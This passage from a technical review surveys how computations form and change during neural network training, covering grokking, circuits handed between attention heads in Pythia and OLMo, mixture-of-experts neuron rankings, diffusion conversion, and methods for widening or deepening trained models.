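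*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases, partly overlapping, on related tasks from group theory. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured how widely the computation was spread across neurons in five new runs on modular addition with 31 numbers. That spread hardly changed after the network began to generalise, so the new distribution had formed during the delay before generalisation.

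Memorisation can also replace a general rule. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general rule doesn't, so below some critical amount of data memorising needs smaller weights than the rule. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all the sums until they generalised, then continued training on a small subset. The networks went back to memorising, and accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The general circuit was still correct on every remaining training example, so this reversal is good evidence that the size of the weights each circuit needs can determine which one survives. The strength of the weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy, as their theory predicted.

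Weight decay is evidently enough to drive the replacement in some settings, but it is not necessary in all of them, and how much grokking depends on it is disputed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) supports the view that it is a main driver, but *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay, while the weights grew during training. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) also reports that a network trained on 80% of the sums without weight decay generalised. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent has other tendencies that favour the general circuit.

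Weight decay also isn't needed to keep the new circuit in place. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by only 0.009 when weight decay was removed after a network had grokked a bracket-matching task.

The old and new computations can share neurons. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition, with many training answers deliberately wrong. The general rule cannot produce those answers, so the network has to keep memorising them. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights gave nearly perfect accuracy on new sums. Keeping only selected whole neurons helped much less. The rule and the memorised answers occupied many of the same neurons, in different frequencies, so weakening one meant changing part of a neuron's weights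 rather than removing the neuron.

### Adding one unit at a time

Networks that start with small weights often learn in steps. The loss stays almost level for a while, drops quickly, and levels off again. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) attributes these steps to changes in the number of units the network effectively uses. A unit can be a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel, which is a small pattern detector that an image network applies across the whole image.

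The explanation builds on two facts from earlier sections: a wide network's landscape contains the critical points of narrower networks, and neurons that have become identical stay identical. A network with 100 neurons can therefore behave for a time like a network with one. Learning then repeats a cycle:

1. The network sits near a saddle that corresponds to the solution of a narrower network, and the loss is almost level.
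2. One additional effective unit grows much faster than the others.
3. The loss drops as the network approaches the best solution it can find with that many units.
4. If this solution is a saddle of the full network, another plateau begins.

Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why the units arrive one at a time. In linear networks, the reason is that some units appear more strongly in the data than others. An effective unit in these networks is a direction linking inputs to outputs, which many neurons can carry together, and each direction grows exponentially at a rate set by its strength in the data. If two directions have strengths of 1 and 0.5 and both start at 0.001, the weaker one is still only about 0.03 when the stronger one reaches 1.

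In simplified attention layers without the usual softmax function, the starting weights are responsible. Growth there resembles the equation

rate of change of v = v²

so a head with a small lead pulls far ahead. If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 after 99 units of time, when the second is still below 0.04.

The researchers tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect on its loss curve, but adding heads to the attention model shortened the plateaus because it brought the largest starting weights closer together. Giving all directions in the data equal strength removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both models.

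For this to happen, the network must start near a state with fewer effective units than the task needs, and the path away from each saddle must stay close to states with only a few more effective units. Large random starting weights usually violate the first condition. Networks with tanh neurons can violate the second. Their neurons align early in training, but their responses become less linear as the weights grow, so the aligned neurons stop acting as a single unit.

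The results on saddles cover fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, including those in deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between saddles is limited to two-layer networks. Simulations of some deeper networks show similar steps, but there is no general theory of which layer of a transformer would gain the next unit.

*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related observation from a small network that learned to imitate another. The learning network's neurons started out nearly identical, and its loss fell quickly at about the times when pairs of neurons became clearly different.

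Adding structure is easier than exchanging it because the remaining error provides a training signal for the addition. At a plateau, the units in use cannot correct the remaining error, but a small unused unit can reduce it. The unused unit's weights therefore grow, slowly at first, without crossing a loss barrier. In the linear case, the equations for this growth contain only the directions that the network has not yet learned. A new unit therefore gets no signal to take over a computation that another unit already performs well, even if the new unit would be a better place for it. An exchange would require two established units to swap computations, with no remaining error to drive either change.

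### A transformer that replaced in-context learning

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied one computation replacing another in a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feedforward layers. Each input showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character for the model to label. The third character was always from the same class as one of the first two, and each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

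The network could solve the task by in-context learning, which here means finding the matching character in the input and copying its label. It could also memorise which label belongs to which class, then find that label in the input and copy it, regardless of the character next to it. To tell the two strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in the input. A network that learns from context then gives the label now next to the matching character, while one that relies on memory gives the original label.

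In-context learning appeared first. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network used both in-context learning and a memory-based strategy. It gradually relied more on the memory-based strategy, which eventually determined all its answers.

Both strategies used the same second layer, whose heads searched the input for the right label and copied it to the output. The first layer's heads initially passed information about each character to the label after it, so that the second layer could match characters, but later they attended to the label's own position instead. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into versions of the network from after the initial stage of training, its behaviour hardly changed. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the shift between strategies stopped there.

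Sharing also helped the first strategy to form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network was stuck on a long plateau, but one given the finished second layer of the memory-based network learned quickly. Second layers from a network that had only ever learned the memory-based strategy also worked, if they were taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Earlier ones weren't developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialised. One algorithm can therefore replace another without having separate weights, contrary to the suggestion in the online discussion.

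Singh and colleagues summarise the process in a small model whose loss has the form

(error of A + μ) × (error of B) + penalty for using both

A stands for in-context learning and B for the memory-based strategy. Each has three parts. They share two of these, and A's third part is quicker to learn than B's. If μ is positive, even a perfect A leaves some loss that only B can remove. In that case, A appears first and fades as B develops. If μ is zero, A removes all the loss and stays.

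This matches the derivation at the start of the section, and the researchers tested it by changing the data. In-context learning was at a disadvantage because the matching example was usually a different drawing of the character to be labelled. When they made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer, but the contrast was weaker because the comparison run had not fully lost in-context learning by the end.

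Weight decay can also preserve the older strategy. Varma and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which in-context learning faded without weight decay but remained strong with it.

In the two-layer network, the first-layer heads changed roles, but no other heads took over their old one, so the network lost the ability to learn from context. For the heads to swap roles, the network would have had to rebuild that ability elsewhere, but once the memory-based strategy solved the task, no error remained to drive this. When the researchers started from networks that had fully learned the memory-based strategy and trained them on the original data, in-context learning did not emerge.

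## Attention heads that change roles while language models train

Singh and colleagues saw heads change roles in a small transformer. Researchers can check for similar changes in larger language models trained on ordinary text, because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, spread over 143,000 steps and 300 billion tokens. Researchers can look for the circuit behind one behaviour in each checkpoint and see whether the same heads and neurons still carry it out.

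### How to follow a circuit

"The key to the cabinet" calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" calls for "are". To choose the right verb, a model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the last word, which only attention heads can do, and use it to favour the matching verb.

G is the average, over many such pairs, of log(p₁/p₂), where p₁ is the model's probability for the verb that fits the first sentence and p₂ is its probability for the verb that fits the second. If a model has learned agreement, G is positive on the first sentences and negative on the second.

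Two interventions measure what a head contributes. Ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many sentences, which removes whatever it carried about this particular subject. Patching replaces it with the output the same head gives on the other sentence of the pair. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, turn the results into two scores:

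necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after patching) / (G − G on the other sentence)

In one of their models, G is 3.48 on the first sentences and −3.48 on the second. Ablating one head lowers G to 1.15, so its necessity is 67%. Patching the same head lowers G to −1.25, a change of 4.73 out of a possible 6.96, so its sufficiency is 68%.

Path patching shows which route a signal takes. The researchers patch a neuron and record the effect, then patch it again while holding one later head at its original value. The part of the effect that disappears must have passed through that head.

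Pythia-1b has about 131,000 feedforward neurons, too many to test one by one at every checkpoint. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate every neuron's effect on G at once, for instance by multiplying each neuron's activity by the slope of G with respect to that activity. Researchers can then check the highest-scoring neurons by ablating or patching them.

Redundancy can make these tests misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes a model with 51 million parameters that correctly recalled a code word from earlier in the text 84% of the time. Removing four first-layer heads together cut this to 15%, while removing them one at a time left accuracies of 83%, 81%, 77% and 60%. The four separate losses add up to about half the joint loss. A search that removes only one head at a time could therefore miss most of this group, along with any change in how much each head contributes.

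### The handover in Pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers of eight heads each, and through ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410m, each with a different random seed. They used 400 pairs of sentence openings like "The guard near the doctors" to find the relevant components and 192 other pairs to test them. A model passes a pair only if it prefers the right verb after both openings.

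Up to step 512, the models favoured singular verbs whatever the subject, so all passed less than 2% of the pairs. By step 2,000, Pythia-1b passed 99.0%. At the end of training it passed 94.8%, and G had risen slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48. The behaviour was nearly stable from step 2,000 on, but the heads responsible for it changed. The table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency, in per cent. Layer numbers start from 0, so layer 15 is the last.

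| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 48.4 | under 2 |
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

No other head reached 9% at any of these steps.

The neurons changed less than the heads. At each checkpoint, the researchers added neurons at the subject's position to a group, in order of attribution score, until the group was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. They estimated that this took 555 neurons at step 2,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 31 at the end of training. Eighteen of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 were still in the final group.

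Path patching showed that the most important neurons worked mainly through head 7 of layer 15 early in training, then through both that head and the one in layer 13, and finally mostly through the layer 13 head. The neurons need not have changed much, because they write to the residual stream, where a head in layer 13 could read a signal that a head in layer 15 was already using.

The two heads also overlapped for a long time. At step 8,000 both carried a substantial part of the signal, so the model did not have to lose the old route before the new one worked. This resembles the gradual shift of weight from A to B in the previous section. The training signal for the change may have come from the model's remaining errors.

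No one knows why training favoured the head in layer 13. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit served as a scaffold for a smaller and more specialised one. The head's position may also have helped, because the final circuit includes eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 that act on the information it moves, whereas a head in the last layer has at most one feedforward layer after it. The new head also collects information from the preposition after the subject, while the old ones read almost only from the subject.

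The rest of the final circuit consists of 18 neurons. Ten of them, in layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. Of the eight later neurons, three push towards the correct verb and five push against it. Together with the layer-13 head, the 18 neurons are 78% necessary and 83% sufficient, compared with 73% and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia. When an adverb such as "often" comes just before the verb, sufficiency drops to 42%, so other components must contribute more there. The head scores in the table come from one type of sentence and might differ for others.

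In the ten runs of Pythia-410m, such changes were common but had no fixed direction. The top three heads changed in every run, although the leading head at step 2,000 was still the leader at the end in four. In the other six runs, the lead passed to an earlier layer three times, to a later layer twice and to another head in the same layer once. This counts against the idea that the task always moves to where later layers can use it.

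Two of those runs had spikes in the loss late in training, and their important neurons changed far more. In one, none of the 12 most important neurons at step 50,000 was in the final group, although the model remained good at agreement. In the other, only one of 35 remained, and the model lost much of its ability and had to relearn it. Two runs are little evidence, but they suggest that a disruption that raises the loss can replace neurons that steady training leaves in place.

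In Pythia-1b, head 7 of layer 13 took over a job from head 7 of layer 15. The study shows this one-way handover, but not whether the two heads swapped jobs. In a swap, the layer-15 head would also have taken over whatever the layer-13 head did before, and the study didn't measure either head on any other task.

### Lasting algorithms and changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that heads can enter and leave a circuit while the circuit's algorithm stays the same. They traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

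One task was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit works in three stages:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The model's main successor head, in layer 5, lost this behaviour near the end of training, as a head in layer 11 showed more of it.

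Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm survived such changes by measuring how much of the relevant effect passed through each stage at successive checkpoints. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the share generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage. They chose the heads again at each checkpoint based on the heads' behavior, so the test shows that the roles persisted, whether or not the same heads filled them.

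Models of different sizes developed in broadly similar ways. Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens in most of the models. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion. Larger models had more components in their circuits and usually kept the same ones for longer. The methods also differed slightly, as Pythia-160m did not use one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names. All the models came from one family trained on the same data, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Harder tasks might allow more variety.

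A much larger model showed more turnover. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied how OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 heads, recalls facts such as the capital of Canada. The researchers examined 40 checkpoints up to step 200,000, plus the final model at about step 651,000. They worked backwards from each predicted word and kept only the components whose contribution was above a threshold. They then sorted the heads by how widely each one contributed, from "general" heads active across whole sentences to "answer-specific" heads active only for the answers to particular facts.

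The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423. General heads were the most stable, and answer-specific heads were the least. The answer-specific heads at step 200,000 had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the final model (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one). For two sets of 99 heads, that would mean 33 in common. Heads moved in and out of use most often in the early and late layers, and less often in layers 10 to 18.

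These categories exaggerate some changes. An answer-specific head that starts to contribute to more words moves into a broader category even if it still performs its original function. A head just below the threshold counts as inactive, and a head counted as inactive may be active on text unrelated to these facts.

The choice of attribution method also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two widely used methods on six tasks and five models. The methods' scores for the same components had a rank correlation of only 0.36, and their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Tigges and colleagues used that method to find their circuits. Yao and colleagues used the other to rank neurons, but confirmed the results by ablation and patching.

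Circuits made of whole heads and feedforward layers were also not specific to their tasks. Under the method with the higher overlap, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29 points, but under 5% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. The heads or neurons identified as a circuit can therefore change between checkpoints even if the network has not reorganised, so direct interventions such as those in Pythia-1b are stronger evidence of reorganisation than attribution alone.

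### Neurons that change inside stable experts

Hakimi and colleagues found feedforward layers more stable than attention heads. But a feedforward layer contains thousands of neurons, and it can stay in a circuit while different neurons take over the computation. Such changes are visible in mixture-of-experts models, which divide a feedforward layer into many small networks, called experts, and use a router to send each token to only a few of them.

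*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output. The score combines the neuron's activity, the norm of its outgoing weights and the weight the router gives its expert. The paper ranks neurons and experts at each checkpoint and compares the rankings. The table shows the median rank correlations during pre-training, the main phase of training on general text.

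| Comparison | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| Experts, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Neurons, first and last checkpoints | 0.337 | 0.450 |

An expert's score is a sum over many neurons, so some of its extra stability comes from averaging. Changes in routing could also have moved the neurons' scores. To check this, Zhou and colleagues picked out intervals in which at most 5% of the routing load shifted but the neuron ranking still changed noticeably. On new text, 209 of the 240 intervals for OLMoE and 22 of the 27 for OpenMoE met both conditions again. In those intervals, the scores changed more within experts than in the experts' totals.

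Much less changed after pre-training. The largest shift after that point came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Neuron rankings from before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. The stages after fine-tuning barely altered the rankings.

These scores measure size rather than function. A neuron can rise in the ranking because its weights have grown, even if it still responds to the same words, and two neurons can swap ranks while their functions stay the same. The results still show that the ranking of neurons within experts can change a good deal while the division of work among the experts stays stable.

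### Induction heads that stayed put

Heads don't always change roles when the training data change. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* followed a GPT-2-type model with 124 million parameters as it trained for 17,600 steps on FineWeb and then for 8,000 steps on OpenWebText, both collections of web text. A head counted as an induction head if it paid the word it should copy at least 50 times as much attention as it would if it spread its attention evenly. The same five heads met this standard at the end of both phases, and each favoured that word about as strongly both times.

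This is limited evidence for stability. Both collections consist of English web text, and the model was already well trained before the switch. The second phase also covered only about 0.5 billion tokens. Pythia-1b trains on that many in about 240 steps, while its handover took tens of thousands of steps. The experiment shows that a modest change of text doesn't quickly dislodge induction heads, but it didn't test a longer or more drastic change.

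### From copying to combining

Some changes during training involve too many attention heads to follow individually. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how models use invented word endings. A prompt might state that "big" adds "-or", "small" adds "-il", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". It then shows words for three of the four combinations and asks for the fourth, "big many", with the new stem "wug". Combining the rules gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings from the closest example, "big one", gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt uses new endings, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

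To find out what controls the choice, the researchers stopped the model from attending either to the misleading ending "-um" in the example or to the word "many" in the question, and measured how far its preference moved. In OLMo-2-7B, the ending mattered more at first, but "many" overtook it between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance (25%) only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the correct form reliably without being given choices at about 3.6 trillion.

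Heads that favoured the correct answer overtook heads that favoured copying during the same interval as the change of control. But no group of five heads accounted for most of the effect, so studying only the leading heads would have captured only part of the change. In OLMo-2-13B, control passed to the question early and then briefly went back, so the change was not always one-way.

Weakening the old strategy didn't produce the new one. In the small model SmolLM2-360M, Yang and colleagues penalised ten copying heads until these put almost no attention on the misleading ending, but the model never wrote the correct form. Practice worked much better in the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, where the researchers replaced 3% of the training text with documents that define endings and then use them. Within 50 million tokens, the preference for the copied answer fell from 82% to nearly zero, and the model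 wrote 56% of the correct forms in full.

### Turning a language model into a diffusion model

An ordinary language model predicts each token from those before it. A masked diffusion model starts with some tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Developers can convert the first kind into the second by continuing to train the same weights on the new task. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B with its converted version, Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with its converted version, DiffuLLaMA.

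For each task, they kept the 1,000 connections with the highest attribution scores in each model. They then calculated the overlap between the two sets and the average depth of the computation, weighting each layer by its share of the total attribution.

| Task | Overlap, Qwen pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Overlap, LLaMA pair | Average layer, LLaMA pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing "John gave a drink to" | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
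| Naming a later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

A model can solve the first two tasks by reading from left to right. The other two depend on the whole sequence, and in those tasks the computation moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier. In the arithmetic task, the Qwen pair shared only about 16 of 1,000 connections.

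The depth results are more robust than the overlaps. The shift towards early layers in the arithmetic and phrase tasks remained when Kong and colleagues kept anywhere from 50 to 1,000 connections, but the overlaps varied with the number kept. Ablation supported both findings. On the drink sentence, removing the connections that the two Qwen models shared cut accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of unshared connections left it at 92%. In the arithmetic task, removing the early-layer structures did more damage than removing random or late ones.

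This relocation is larger than the one in Pythia-1b, but the conditions were different. Conversion changed the training task and let the heads attend to later text, so the existing arrangement was no longer good enough. The comparison also uses only examples that the models solved both before and after conversion, about 20% of the examples in the arithmetic task. Because it includes no models from partway through conversion, it can't show whether the old computation gradually moved to earlier layers or faded while a new one formed there.

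### Has anyone seen two heads exchange jobs?

None of these studies reports two heads exchanging roles, but most of them could not have recognised an exchange. A study that follows a single task cannot show what a head does after it stops contributing to that task. Tigges and colleagues tracked several roles in the same model, which could in principle reveal an exchange, but in the cases they describe, one head loses a role and another takes it up. The categories in the OLMo-7B study are too broad to reveal an exchange, since two heads can both be "general" and do quite different things.

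To detect an exchange, researchers would have to test both heads on both jobs at several checkpoints. In an exchange, job 1 would pass from head A to head B while job 2 passed from B to A. Researchers would also need to ablate groups of heads, because a third head that can do either job could make both A and B look unimportant halfway through the exchange. If the two heads are in the same layer, researchers could also compare their weights directly, since after an exact swap each head's four weight matrices would match those the other had before.

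## Growing a trained network wider or deeper

Gradient descent cannot add a neuron or a layer, but a developer can pause training, enlarge the network and continue. This model growth is function-preserving if the enlarged network initially gives exactly the same outputs as the small one. Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens introduced the idea in 2016 with a method called Net2Net. It widens a layer by duplicating neurons and deepens a network by inserting layers that pass on their input unchanged (Wang, Su and colleagues, *LEMON*, 2024).

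### Splitting one neuron into two

A neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a contributes a·σ(w·x) to the next layer. If it is replaced by two copies, each with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a/2, their contributions add up to the same amount, so the network's output doesn't change. But the copies also have the same gradients, so they stay identical throughout training, and the wider layer can't compute anything the original couldn't.

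An unequal split avoids this. If the copies have outgoing weights of 0.7a and 0.3a, their contributions still add up to the original one. The slope for the outgoing weight is the same for both copies, but the slope for the incoming weights is proportional to each copy's outgoing weight. A step that would have moved the original's incoming weights by 0.10 in some direction now moves the copies' by 0.07 and 0.03. The copies then respond to slightly different patterns, and further training can increase the difference.

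Making copies differ is called symmetry breaking. Net2Net does this by adding noise to the weights, which changes the network's output a little. Wang and colleagues instead divide the output weights unequally between the copies, which keeps the network's output exactly the same. They do the same with attention heads, copying each head whole.

An unequal split has no effect if the small network has already reached a critical point, because the wider network then starts on the line of critical points that Brea and colleagues described. Growing the network before training has converged avoids this problem because some gradient remains.

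Adam can also slow the separation, because it evens out differences in gradient size. If its running averages are reset, Adam gives the incoming weights of both copies almost the same first update, even though one copy's gradient is more than twice as large as the other's. It also gives their outgoing weights equal updates, so the smaller ones change proportionally more. Once the copies' outgoing weight vectors point in different directions, their gradients also differ in direction, and Adam no longer cancels the difference.

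Transformers need one more adjustment because they repeatedly normalise the vectors they process, in many designs by subtracting the average of the coordinates and dividing by their spread. Adding coordinates can therefore change all the old ones. Wang and colleagues fill the new coordinates with the average of the old ones, which leaves the average unchanged and makes the new coordinates zero after normalisation. They then correct the spread with a constant factor, which is √(512/768), or about 0.82, for growth from 512 to 768 coordinates. Compared with training from scratch, the full method reduced the computation needed to train image transformers by up to 56.7% and to train the language model BERT by 33.2%.

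### Following the small network's course

Copies that stay identical don't necessarily learn at the same speed as the original neuron. When a neuron is split equally into two copies, each outgoing weight is half as large as the original but receives the full gradient. With plain gradient descent, the sum of the two weights therefore changes twice as much as the original weight would have. Halving their learning rate corrects this. The incoming weights receive only half the original gradient, so their learning rate has to double. Adam's steps don't depend on the size of the gradient, so with Adam only the outgoing weights need a different rate.

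*μpscaling Small Models* proves a general version of this. Suppose a developer makes k copies of every hidden neuron and divides each weight by the number of copies of the neuron it reads from. If the developer also rescales the learning rates, weight decay and optimizer settings to match, the wide network computes the same function as the small one after every later training step on the same data. The theorem covers most standard architectures, including those with attention, convolution and normalisation, provided the final layer averages its inputs instead of summing them. It also covers common optimizers, including Adam.

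The large network can therefore follow the same course of training as the small one, and if it starts exactly on that course it never leaves it, even though its hidden layers have k² times as many weights. The method adds random noise to the copied weights so that the network can leave this course. Too little noise leaves the copies nearly identical, and too much makes the network lose what it has learned.

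The noise scales with width by the same rule as random starting weights. Developers can therefore find the best noise level and learning rate by growing a narrow network, then use them to grow a wide one. In tests that doubled the width of GPT-2 models, the best settings were the same for starting widths of 128, 256 and 512.

The grown networks learned faster than equally wide networks trained from scratch and reached a similar or lower training loss. This held for GPT-2 on web text, a simple network on tabular data and an image-recognition ResNet. But on new images, the grown ResNet did worse than the one trained from scratch. The theory describes only how training proceeds, so it doesn't explain this difference.

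### Doubling the width halfway through training

Growth saves more computation the longer the network stays small. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *SPARKLING* that most earlier work on width enlarged the model within the first 10–30% of training. They wanted to widen it halfway through, although a sudden change at that point is more likely to disrupt what the model has learned.

Yu and colleagues first rescale the weights so that growth doesn't change the root mean square of the activations (the square root of the average squared value of the numbers that neurons pass on). Training has adjusted each transformer block's output to the scale of the residual stream. If growth made that output much larger, it would outweigh the rest of the stream, and if growth made it much smaller, the block would contribute little.

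The right factor for scaling down the weights depends on how the new ones are chosen. Suppose a neuron adds up 512 products of inputs and weights, and growth doubles this to 1,024. If the new products are unrelated to the old ones, the typical size of the sum grows by a factor of √2, so the weights must be divided by √2. If the new products are copies of the old ones, the sum doubles exactly, so the weights must be halved, which leaves the output unchanged.

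In the first tests, copying gave the worst final loss of five ways to fill in the new weights, although it might seem the safest choice. The jump in loss at the moment of growth predicted the final loss poorly. Combining random and copied weights caused a larger jump than combining random weights and zeros, but led to a lower final loss.

Yu and colleagues attribute the poor result of copying to identical gradients, and they make two changes to the optimizer so that the copies diverge from the originals. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradients and another of their squares. If the copies are given the same averages as the originals, or if all the averages are reset to zero, the copies and originals stay identical. The first change is therefore to keep the averages for the original weights and reset only those for the new ones.

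For example, suppose a weight's recent gradients averaged 1 when it was copied, and the original and the copy both receive a next gradient of −1. With Adam's usual settings, the original's average falls only to 0.8, so the original keeps decreasing. The copy's average starts at zero and turns negative, so the copy increases and the two weights diverge.

The second change raises the learning rate for the new weights only. The rate rises over 250 steps to 1.3 times its current value and then declines again. The original weights keep their normal schedule, which avoids disturbing them. In a comparison run, raising the rate for all the weights worked less well.

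Yu and colleagues tested the method on a version of OLMoE that had 2.56 billion weights and used 450 million of them for each token. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, doubled its width and trained it on another 100 billion. The table compares the result with models that had the doubled width from the start. Each cell gives the final loss, followed by the average score on 12 benchmarks. Without growth, the small model reached a loss of 2.3673 and a score of 57.26.

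| What doubled in width | Trained from scratch | Plain copying | SPARKLING | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.3096; 59.64 | 2.3276; 58.96 | 2.3153; 60.30 | 20% |
| Residual stream | 2.2795; 60.46 | 2.3082; 59.25 | 2.2933; 61.13 | 25% |
| Both | 2.2225; 60.89 | 2.2615; 60.89 | 2.2415; 62.55 | 35% |

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights used per token times the number of tokens. When both widths doubled, the model used 0.45 billion weights per token in the first half of training and 1.5 billion in the second. Training the large model from scratch uses 1.5 billion throughout, so growth needs (0.45 + 1.5)/(1.5 + 1.5), or 65%, of the computation. Training time fell from 209 to 140 hours. Growing a model halfway through training saves at most 50% of the computation, however small the starting model is.

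With the same number of training tokens, models grown with SPARKLING had a slightly higher final loss than models trained from scratch. They achieved 84–90% of the reduction in loss that the larger width made possible. When Yu and colleagues instead gave both approaches the same amount of computation, the grown models had the lower loss.

The benchmark scores make the grown models' advantage look clearer than it is. More than half of SPARKLING's lead over training from scratch came from a single arithmetic test, on which it scored 66.0 against 55.0 when both widths doubled. On the other tests the differences were small, and some favoured training from scratch.

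Plain copying also did better than we would expect from the argument about identical gradients. If the copies had stayed exactly identical, the larger model should have gained little over the small one. It achieved about 70% of the possible reduction in loss, so the copies must have separated to some extent. Rounding errors could have started this, since a tiny difference can grow if the identical copies are at a saddle point.

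When the experts doubled in width, dividing the outgoing weights 1:2 instead of equally gave more than three quarters of the full SPARKLING method's improvement in final loss, with no extra computation. The final loss was 2.3276 with an equal split, 2.3180 with a 1:2 split, and 2.3153 with SPARKLING.

The advantage also depends on the model. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, SPARKLING reached a loss of 2.4801, barely lower than the 2.4809 from plain copying. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) likewise finds that no method is always best for dense language models. Whether it is better to preserve the function or to break the symmetry depends on how training continues after growth.

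### Copied, random and zero layers

A new transformer block that outputs zero leaves the network's output unchanged, because each block only adds to the residual stream. It is the transformer version of the pass-through layer in Net2Net. The simplest way to make the block output zero is to set all its weights to zero, but then it cannot learn. As in the u·v example, each weight's slope contains another weight as a factor, so every slope is zero too.

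Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, compares this with other ways to start the new layers.

| How the new layers start | Is the output unchanged? | Do the new layers learn well? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of trained layers | No | Yes |
| Random weights | No | Yes |
| All weights zero | Yes | No |
| Copies with the last weight matrix set to zero | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows show a conflict between preserving the network's function and letting the new layers learn. A copied layer processes the vectors a second time, and a random layer adds noise to them, so both raise the loss at first. But both pass signals of a normal size through the network and receive useful gradients.

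The last row shows a way to avoid the conflict. The layer outputs zero because its last matrix is zero, but the copied weights before that matrix still give it nonzero inputs. The matrix therefore has a nonzero gradient and changes at the first step, after which the weights before it get a gradient too. In the u·v example, this corresponds to starting with v at zero and u at a nonzero value. In Bu's tests, such layers learned as fast as full copies and caused no jump in loss.

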